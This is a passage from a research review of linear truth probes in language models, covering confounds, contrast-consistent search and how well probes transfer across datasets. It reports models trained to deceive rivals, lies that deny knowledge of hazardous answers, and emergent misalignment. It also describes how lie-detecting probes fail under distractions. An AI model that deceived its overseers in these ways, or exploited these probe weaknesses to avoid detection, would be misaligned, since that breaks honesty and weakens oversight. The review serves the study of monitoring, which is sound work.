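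The three formats have equal weight, so truth and compliance agree in two-thirds of the data and disagree in one-third. The difference of means would then be 2t + (2/3)c. In the compliance set, the average correct answer differs from the average wrong one by 2t − 2c, so if t and c are perpendicular, the gap between their scores would be

(2t + (2/3)c)·(2t − 2c) = 4|t|² − (4/3)|c|²

The compliance component would now have to be about 1.7 times as long as the truth component to reverse the ranking. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can further reduce the compliance component's influence because compliance now varies within each class.

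The new probe scored 1.000 on compliance, up from 0.105 for the chat-format probe without the added questions. An ablation, in which they changed one part of the design at a time, indicates what caused the improvement. All four versions here use statements about cities and Spanish words:

| Version of the probe | Shared character prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, read at the statement's last token | 0.607 | 0.070 |
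| Read at the token that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Demands for wrong answers added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on the character answers came from reading the activations at a different token, which doesn't change the false statements used for contrast. Adding the new questions then reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 11.5% to 2.5%. On compliance, almost all the gain came from the new questions. Anyone comparing probes from different papers should therefore check where each one reads the activations before attributing a difference to the false statements.

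The perfect scores on the confounder sets are less impressive than they look, because the training data resemble the tests. Like the compliance and likelihood sets, the new questions set correctness against a system prompt and against the model's own preference. Von Klinski and colleagues write that these scores should not be a big surprise. The improvement on the character answers is better evidence because no training example contains a character, although the shared prompt still sets truth against what the system prompt calls for. The rise on the belief set, from 0.791 to 1.000, is also encouraging, since the training data include no one with a private belief.

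Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With rivals, the two are opposites. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through training to deceive every rival, a probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000.

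Jayabahu also compared the ally-only and mixed directions in four models trained to deceive. Their cosine similarities at the final layer were 0.53 to 0.59, so the new training data rotated the direction considerably. But the mixed probes had about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the difference. And because the prompt states the bit, the probes might be detecting a stored copy of it instead of anything like a belief.

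Aliasing does not always lead to failure. In a version of Mistral-7B that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.969 on rival trials. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained on allies under different prompts were perfectly accurate on new ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A perfect score on data like the training set therefore does not show which property a probe has learned.

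### Signs of further confounds

Likelihood, compliance and belief do not fully explain the results of von Klinski and colleagues. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 or higher on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 under the shared character prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

The Llama results support the same conclusion. The probe that contrasts repeating with contradicting the system prompt had the lowest compliance score (0.032) but the highest score of any existing probe under the shared prompt (0.901). Across the nine existing probes, scores under the shared prompt barely correlate with scores on any of the three sets (correlations between −0.10 and 0.06). Nine probes are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the probes also differ in layer and token. The ablation is much better evidence than the comparison between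 probes that confounds cause failures in role-play.

In all three models, the new probe performed worst on a character from fiction. Under the shared prompt, the probe's AUROC for the *Harry Potter* wizard was 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may mix facts about fictional worlds with facts about the real one because training data describe those fictional worlds at length and consistently. The same concern applies to the fictional statements that Dies and colleagues put in their contrast class.

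The directions may also track the wording of the reply. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) computed directions by having models play deceptive and honest characters and subtracting the average activations. They applied these directions to lies about knowledge, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it does know. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. When lies and honest replies both read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the role-play directions from Llama's middle layer separated them no better than random directions did.

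Al Zami and colleagues then kept the reply constant by placing the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not in a fourth. This contrast controls the reply better than any in the table, but the questions may be a confound, because a text classifier could tell the answerable ones from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

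### The effect of preceding text

In all these experiments the probe scores an answer within a context, and context can affect a truth direction even without a character or instruction. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before a hypothesis and measured how the probe's estimate of whether the hypothesis was true changed. Some change is desirable. For example, if a text says that New York is in the northern hemisphere, the probe should give a lower estimate to the claim that the city's shortest days are in June.

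In an experiment with science questions and Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe was trained without premises. The average probability it gave that a hypothesis was true was 0.50 when the hypothesis stood alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But unrelated premises, and premises whose letters had been replaced at random, shifted the estimate by about as much as the real premises did.

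The training data mattered here too. When Schouten and colleagues included the real premises in training, the same kind of probe became more accurate, and the effect of irrelevant text fell to a little over half that of the real premises. A direction fitted to isolated statements therefore responds to context that was absent from its training data, often inappropriately. This is a reason for caution when applying any probe trained on single sentences to conversations, where the preceding text is much longer.

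Role-play could also change what a model represents as true, and a probe that followed the character would then be detecting a real change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* investigated this with 15 historical characters, including Darwin and Thucydides. It compared falsehoods that each character would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so a difference between them reflects the character's beliefs rather than present-day truth.

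Character prompts had a small, selective effect. The scores of falsehoods the character would have believed fell less than those of other falsehoods, but generally stayed on the false side. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale from 0 for false statements to 1 for true ones. More intensive character training raised them by 0.12.

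The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. It raised falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. A truth direction refitted to the misaligned model with the same true and false statements had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original model's direction. Changing the model can therefore rotate the truth direction as much as changing the false statements used to fit it.

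The study also fitted a direction to the difference between believed and rejected falsehoods. This direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, so a probe can in principle track truth without tracking a character's beliefs. Whether a given probe separates the two depends on its training data, as the belief set indicates.

These results are more consistent than the weak plain-text probe in von Klinski and colleagues' table might suggest. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that plain-text probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred to chat format only in deeper layers and did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. It used layer 56 for its main comparisons, whereas von Klinski and colleagues read their plain-text probe at layer 18. That probe's poor performance with characters may therefore be partly due to the chat format. The two studies also score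 different text. One uses statements placed in the user's message, and the other uses answers the models produced, which are closer to what a lie detector would be used on.

### Truth or the model's preferred answer?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness mostly track which answer the model prefers. An answer basin is the set of all continuations that give the same answer to a question, and its mass is their total probability. This differs from the likelihood of any one sentence, because many differently worded replies can give the same answer. In most of their probing experiments, Yu and colleagues estimated the mass by giving the model a fixed list of answers and measuring its preference among them, with the list in several different orders.

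Researchers trained probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers, always labelling the correct one as positive. In one condition the model strongly preferred the correct answer in each pair, and in the other it strongly preferred the wrong one. They tested both sets of probes on the same new questions against a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. Probes from the first condition beat the baseline and probes from the second did worse in all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets (science questions, social bias and safety).

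In a further experiment, the probes learned only to rank pairs of wrong answers by the model's preference. They still chose the correct answer for 70–83% of new science questions, depending on the model, compared with 50–65% for the baseline. A probe can therefore look like a truth probe even when both classes in its training data are false.

However, most of these results would also be expected if the direction represented what the model believes to be true, because selecting questions the model gets wrong does not separate preference from belief. A model that prefers a wrong answer to a science question is often mistaken about the answer. Labelling the correct answer "true" then trains the probe against the model's belief, so the probe would be expected to do badly. Also, if a model finds one wrong answer more plausible than another, ranking the two by preference may amount to ranking them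 by how true they seem to the model.

Instructions and incentives can make the answer a model prefers differ from the true one. In the likelihood game, the model almost always prefers a wrong answer to a question it can easily answer correctly, yet the chat-format probe of von Klinski and colleagues ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The questions that demand a wrong answer are similar, and a linear probe can learn to label those correctly too. These results count against the idea that linear probes can find only the model's preference for the next answer. They are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis that Yu and colleagues propose, in which probes track preference when nothing in their training data distinguishes it from truth.

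## Directions found without labels

Almost all the directions discussed so far depend on someone labeling statements as true or false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, doesn't use such labels. It pairs each question with both answers, so "Are cats mammals? Yes" is contrasted with "Are cats mammals? No". Both texts contain the same question, so they match in topic, names and familiarity, which removes several of the confounds described above. But the method has to identify truth from the arrangement of the activations alone.

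### How contrast-consistent search works

The method first turns each question *q* into a contrast pair of two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". Other opposed answers work too, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation φ(x) at the last token of each.

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word and in their truth, and the word is the more obvious difference. To remove it, CCS normalises the two sides separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text:

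φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ_Yes  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ_No

Both sides now average zero, so the last word alone no longer separates them. A linear probe then scores each normalised activation and converts the score into a probability, p(x), that the statement is true, as in logistic regression.

Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average of two terms over all the pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

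confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it perfectly, so the confidence term penalises pairs in which neither probability is near 0. Some examples:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
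| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]

This gives 0.85 for the top row and 0.15 for the row below it. The two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so CCS finds a line without determining which end is "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end with the higher accuracy on the test set. This choice uses labels, and it means that accuracy cannot fall below 50% on any test set. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels.

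### What does the work

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, excluding one model whose training had covered most of the datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for favouring one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

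CCS also remained accurate when prompts opened with wrongly answered questions. In the model UnifiedQA, these prompts lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prompts had little effect on most of the other models' answers, so this result comes from a single model.

The motivation for CCS was that truth obeys a rule of logic that few other features in a model would obey. A simpler method ignores this rule. For each question, it subtracts the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation, then takes the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that this is about 97–98% as effective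 as CCS, which suggests that most of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. The simpler method achieves about 95% of CCS's gain over the 50% that guessing would give.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, but 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. The latter stayed low even when they blocked the trivial solution that the confidence term is meant to prevent. They argue that confident probabilities require large scores, which are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term pulls the probe towards the most prominent feature in the activations.

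The consistency term can still help at some tokens, where the most prominent difference within a pair is something other than truth. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop instead of the answer word, the first principal component of the differences was only 51% accurate on city statements, while the second was 97% accurate and CCS about 98%. Emmons's conclusion still holds for the averages that Burns and colleagues reported.

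### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any rule *h* that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "Yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

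A second theorem shows that, for any trained probe, every classifier of the questions has a probe with the same loss, if the confidence term is first made symmetric so that a probability near 1 counts as confident just as a probability near 0 does. The new probe replaces both of the trained probe's probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* wherever the trained probe's answer differs from the classifier's. This changes the sign of the quantity inside the consistency term but not its square, and it leaves the symmetric confidence term unchanged.

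The theorems show that these probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them and that a linear probe may not be able to express them. Being linear limits a probe on new questions, because it can follow a rule there only if something in the activations does. It limits the probe much less on the training questions, since with 600 questions and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can usually fit almost any division of the questions into two groups. Many solutions therefore have a low loss, and which one training reaches depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser.

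Even high accuracy is not enough to identify which direction a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues cite Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the text to see what CCS training finds. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B and an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B called T5-FLAN-XXL. They trained each CCS probe from 50 random starting points.

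In one experiment, the model read a film review followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. The word "Banana" was added after this statement for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. In Chinchilla, the accuracy of methods that use no labels fell to 50% on sentiment. The first principal component and a clustering method separated "Banana" from "Shed" well, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so perfectly. Logistic regression trained with labels could still classify sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

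The effect varied with the model and the data. On a topic-classification task in Chinchilla, truth remained the most prominent difference, and the first principal component still captured it. T5-FLAN-XXL was also less affected.

These results are puzzling at first, because "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair and ought to cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that the word can survive the subtraction if the model also represents its combination with the answer. Their argument is easiest to follow with plus and minus signs. Let *s* be 1 for the answer "positive" and −1 for "negative", *r* be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and *d* be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose the activation is

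a = μ + s w + r v + d u + sr t + sd m

The vectors w, v and u represent the answer, the review's sentiment and the added word. The product sr is 1 when the answer fits the review, so t is the truth direction. The product sd is 1 when the answer is "positive" and the added word is "Banana", or when the answer is "negative" and the added word is "Shed". The vector m represents this combination of answer and added word.

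If reviews and words are balanced, normalising each side removes μ and w. Subtracting the "negative" text from the "positive" one then removes v and u, which are the same in both, and leaves

φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) = 2r t + 2d m

The two terms have the same form. Each takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair, as the consistency term requires, and the differences don't show that *r* is the answer and *d* the distraction. If t and m are perpendicular, the first principal component lies along whichever is longer.

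CCS also favours the longer vector. Suppose t has length 1 and m has length 2. A probe of length 1 along t gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, with a loss of 0.072. A probe of length 1 along m gives 0.88 and 0.12, with a loss of 0.014. Lengthening either probe would bring its loss towards 0, as the theorems imply, but the loss along m is lower at any given probe length.

The formula also shows why CCS needs balanced answers. If the share *k* of positive reviews is not one half, *r* does not average zero, and normalising removes part of the truth term along with the answer word. The variance left along t is 4k(1 − k) times its balanced value, which comes to 36% when nine reviews in ten are positive and zero when all of them are. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets, and argues that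 a method that depends on balancing is not truly unsupervised.

### Opinions and prompts

Texts in real datasets rarely end with an unrelated word like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. A character called Alice, introduced as an expert whom everyone copies, said at random that each film review was positive or negative. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention of her opinion was enough for the unsupervised methods to predict it instead of the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, it took about five mentions.

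Here m is easy to interpret because sd is 1 when the answer agrees with Alice. But the probe doesn't necessarily represent her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it could just be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice.

A further experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and getting every topic right except companies, and it explained that Alice is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". Half the test texts were about companies. In Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but classified other topics well. The first principal component and the clustering method mostly stayed correct, as did all the methods in T5-FLAN-XXL. When Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on three other models, CCS was highly accurate. The evidence that CCS follows implied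 opinions is therefore much weaker than the evidence about stated ones.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without adding any distraction. They gave the model TruthfulQA questions with no instruction, with an instruction to interpret them literally, or with the same instruction addressed to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did worse without an instruction. They argue that a detector of knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt includes one.

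In the replication by Laurito and colleagues, which used Mistral-7B and a different set of misleading claims, the first principal component was 66% accurate without an instruction and 79% accurate with either version of it. Logistic regression with labels was 81% accurate in all three cases. The activations seem to have contained the answers under every prompt, and the instructions made truth more prominent. This is evidence against the explanation that the instruction makes the model work out the answer more carefully and so gives a probe more to find, at least for this model and these claims.

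### Normalising by cluster

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix that follows from the same algebra. The average of the two texts in a pair is μ + r v + d u, which contains the added word but not its combination with the answer. They cluster the pairs by these averages, then normalise each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the "Banana" pairs and another all the "Shed" pairs, *d* is constant within each cluster, so normalising removes d m and leaves only the truth term.

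| Mistral-7B, film reviews | Ordinary normalisation | By cluster |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, random words | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| First principal component, random words | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| CCS, Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| First principal component, Alice's opinion | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 with random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion. The repair therefore recovered a good part of the loss, except for the principal component in the Alice experiment. Few of the CCS probes in that experiment predicted Alice's opinion, even before the repair. Most of them just failed, a milder result than Farquhar and colleagues found.

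The repair could also remove the truth term, because the pair average contains the review's sentiment, *r* v, as well as the added word. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, *r* would be constant within each group, and normalising would delete the truth term and keep the distraction. Laurito and colleagues mention as a limitation that the pair average must contain no information about the right answer. A model that had worked out the answer before reading "Yes" or "No" might well violate this condition. The method also did not reduce prompt sensitivity, where there is no separate distraction to remove.

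### Models trained to give wrong answers

Training, like adding an opinion to the text, can make a model's answers differ from the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), Mallen and Belrose trained models to give wrong answers in some contexts and right ones in others. Middle-layer probes fitted only on contexts where the model answered truthfully still tracked the truth in contexts where it gave wrong answers. This worked for both probes fitted with labels and unsupervised ones.

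This result is compatible with the failures that Farquhar and colleagues found, because the two studies introduced the distraction at different stages. Farquhar and colleagues put it in the data used to fit the probe, where it could be more prominent than truth. Mallen and Belrose fitted their probes on examples where nothing prompted the model to answer wrongly, and added the misleading context only at test time. A direction found without labels can evidently still work in a misleading context, provided that truth was the most prominent difference in the training pairs.

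Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter logical requirements would guarantee this, because a character's beliefs are about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, and a consistency test therefore cannot separate them. One reply is that only a few features in a model behave like knowledge, so a researcher could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because predicting internet text requires representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. No experiment described here measured how many there are, so the disagreement remains open.

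### Later methods

Several later studies tried to improve the search. Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, proposed a different loss with an adjustable setting. One value of the setting gives probes very similar to those from CCS, and another gave higher accuracy, though this result is tentative.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the training in CCS with a calculation that has an exact solution and doesn't depend on a random start. It looks for directions along which the two texts in a pair have opposite scores, relative to how much the activations vary along them. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable, and usually between the best and worst of 30 CCS runs on the others.

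The calculation returns a set of directions, each with a number that measures how strongly it separates the pairs. One number much larger than the rest suggests that the pairs differ in a single feature, while several large numbers suggest that they differ in more than one. COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, had two large numbers. In one question, a man has cut into a queue, and the possible answers are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The strongest direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, and it was no better than guessing at picking the right answer. This distraction came from the choice of wrong answers and had not been added deliberately. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%).

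The same approach gave three perpendicular directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether the city is in the country named, and the third separated negated statements from affirmative ones. This is a useful check on Bürger and colleagues' account of negation because the calculation used no true/false labels, although it needed the sentences in matched groups of four.

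*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding tests so far. Canavan and colleagues compared CCS, principal components, prompting methods and combinations of probes on Llama 3.1. They also tested a probe fitted to labelled statements from an easier task, the "x is larger than y" comparisons of Marks and Tegmark, hoping it would carry over to harder tasks.

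In tests on solutions to school mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, adding extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. We would expect this pattern if the length of m determines the outcome.

A set of political claims already contained a distraction, the political leaning of each claim. The prompt was about whether the claim was factually correct, but the predictions of every method except combinations of many principal components matched the claim's leaning better than its accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt was about explicitness. The combinations of components did not help on these comments.

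CCS and the first principal component did much worse than with balanced data when all the mathematics solutions used for training were correct, as the formula predicts. When all the solutions were wrong, both methods did about as well as with balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. Perhaps some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, so truth still varies within the set.

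In a more realistic test, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The training data were at least 99% safe. The probe fitted to number comparisons did not use these data. Its AUROC was 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter one. No other method exceeded 0.75.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics solutions with claims about political values, which play a similar role to Neither statements. A good method would give the value claims scores near the middle. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none gave much more confident scores to mathematics than to values. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains that some unsupervised methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, and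 that one prompting method marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

### What labels change

Labels solve the problem that Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated. Suppose that *r* and *d* have a correlation of ρ and that both are balanced. Averaging the pair differences separately for positive and negative reviews, then subtracting one average from the other, gives

θ = 4(t + ρm)

A direction found without labels depends on how long m is compared with t, whereas m affects a direction found with labels only to the extent that it correlates with truth. When "Banana" or Alice's opinion is random, that correlation, ρ, is 0, so m has no effect on the labeled direction, however prominent it is. This is consistent with the scores of 0.94 and 0.85 that logistic regression reached in Mistral-7B.

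But if Alice were right about every review in the training set, ρ would be 1 and the direction would be proportional to t + m. As with truth and compliance, labels could not separate t from m. Only reviews that Alice gets wrong would help separate them, so the result would still depend on which examples are chosen.

Labels from another task offer less protection. The probe that Canavan and colleagues fitted to correctly labeled number comparisons still followed political leaning on the political claims. Statements like "x is larger than y" don't vary in political leaning, so their labels couldn't help the fitting method exclude it.

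Methods that find a truth direction without labels still depend on the choice of false statements. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Someone has to write the questions and both answers, and in COPA those choices made pleasantness more prominent than truth. A direction found without labels therefore has the same confounds as one found with labels, and the method can also pick up a distracting feature unrelated to truth instead.

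The argument for unlabelled methods is that they can be used on questions whose answers nobody knows, where supervised fitting on the task itself is impossible. But nobody can measure the probe's accuracy on those questions either. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures there could go unnoticed, for example if someone used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would miss.

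## Whether one direction serves all datasets

The number-comparison probe that Canavan and colleagues tested could rank safe computer commands above malicious ones, but on political claims it followed political leaning. Mixed results like this could mean that a model has one truth direction that most training sets recover only roughly, or that it has many directions, each for its own kind of statement, some of which overlap.

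Both pictures fit one formula. Write the difference of means for dataset *k* as

θ_k = g + s_k

where g is the part common to all datasets and s_k is the part peculiar to dataset *k*. The peculiar part includes the confounds of that dataset's foil, along with anything about truth that the model represents only for that kind of statement. If all these parts are perpendicular, the direction from dataset *k* separates the average true and false statements of another dataset by |g|², and those of its own dataset by |g|² + |s_k|². A drop in performance on new data therefore shows only that the peculiar part matters. Performance at chance would suggest that g is missing, though even that can happen when two confounds work against each other, as association does on affirmative and negated statements.

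### Probes that stay within their task

Azizian and colleagues make the best-known case against a shared direction. They had three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets and used another language model to mark the answers. They then trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Probes trained on three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on each other's datasets, but probes for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer.

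The directions differed between datasets too. In the main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The coordinates with nonzero weights overlapped by more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions and by less than 15% for most other pairs.

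The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for some of these cosines, since even 0.4 is far above chance. The sparse probes are also weaker evidence than they look, because when several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one of them somewhat arbitrarily. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two sparse probes fitted to separate samples of the same task.

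*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines between directions for correct answers on school science questions, university-style biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No cosine was above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

Azizian and colleagues use the model's own mistakes as their wrong answers, an unusual choice that may explain much of the disagreement with other work. The model often lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A probe can still do well by detecting uncertainty, or signs that a calculation has gone wrong, and these could easily look different in history and arithmetic. If such probes fail to transfer, that is weaker evidence about whether one direction works for statements like "Paris is in Japan", which the model can recognise as false.

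### The same statements after an instruction

Low cosines between datasets are hard to interpret without knowing how much a direction moves when the statements stay the same but the surrounding prompt changes. Poulis and colleagues provide a baseline for this. They fitted one probe to plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and another to the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:".

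For simple facts, negations and conjunctions, the two directions were almost perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though the true and false statements had not changed. The final token was a full stop for one probe and a colon for the other, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge. Noise in the fitting is also unlikely to explain the difference, because directions fitted after differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another.

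Question-answering datasets usually differ in prompt format as well as in their false answers. A difference in format alone can bring the cosine between two datasets' truth directions near zero, so a cosine that low may not be caused by the false answers.

Adding an instruction changed how the probes ranked statements less than it changed the orientation of their directions. Probes trained on plain statements did much worse on instructed ones only in some layers, and arithmetic probes declined less than factual ones. The instruction also improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements without an instruction and 1.0 with one. Perhaps an explicit question makes the model prepare its answer in a common form, whatever the subject. That form doesn't seem to be tied to a particular answer word, since instructions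 asking for "True/False" and for "Yes/No" gave similar directions.

### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, argue that probes usually fail on other datasets because their training data has too little variety. A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight, which belong to three kinds of task absent from training. The logistic-regression probe's accuracy rose to 69%, and a difference-of-means probe reached 70%. Asking the model whether the answer was right gave 65%.

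The variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The formula above predicts this. Averaging directions from many datasets leaves g unchanged and partly cancels the unrelated dataset-specific parts, while adding examples from one dataset only makes the estimate of its own s_k more precise.

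Adding training examples from the test datasets raised the logistic-regression probe's accuracy to 79%. Without those examples, the probe had achieved about two-thirds of that improvement over guessing, which would score 50%, on kinds of task it had not seen.

The largest gain was on XSum, a set of news summaries, where accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. The true summaries come from the dataset, but Liu and colleagues generally had GPT-4 write convincing false answers when a dataset supplied none, so a probe trained on these summaries could learn to recognise GPT-4's style. If so, the problem may extend beyond XSum, because a style shared by the false answers in many of the training datasets would remain after averaging and become part of g. Style can't fully explain the results, though, since the difference-of-means probe was also 73% accurate on Story Cloze, a set of short stories that comes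 with its own wrong endings.

This "hyperplane" is also not quite a truth direction in the sense used for the other studies, because Liu and colleagues found it in the joined outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Probes on the residual stream were at least three percentage points less accurate.

Bao and colleagues found that probes can carry over to question answering without pooling tasks in this way. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative and negated statements about six topics, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. The probes did better than chance on both. On MMLU, they had a higher AUROC than most probes trained on MMLU. One likely reason is that facts about cities and animals are easy, but the model doesn't know many of the MMLU answers.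 This makes the exam's labels a noisy guide to what the model represents as true.

The transfer is useful but limited. When Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter TriviaQA answers, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. Their figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold might reject more wrong answers. But these were again the model's own answers, so the model presumably represented some of them as true.

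### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides with their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model has directions of every degree of generality, some of which work for nearly all statements, some for a few kinds and some for only one.

Their main datasets cover five types of truth. Definitional statements are true by the meaning of their words ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical statements describe the world, and logical statements follow by inference. Fictional statements are true within a story ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Ethical statements describe an action and then give a verdict, either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

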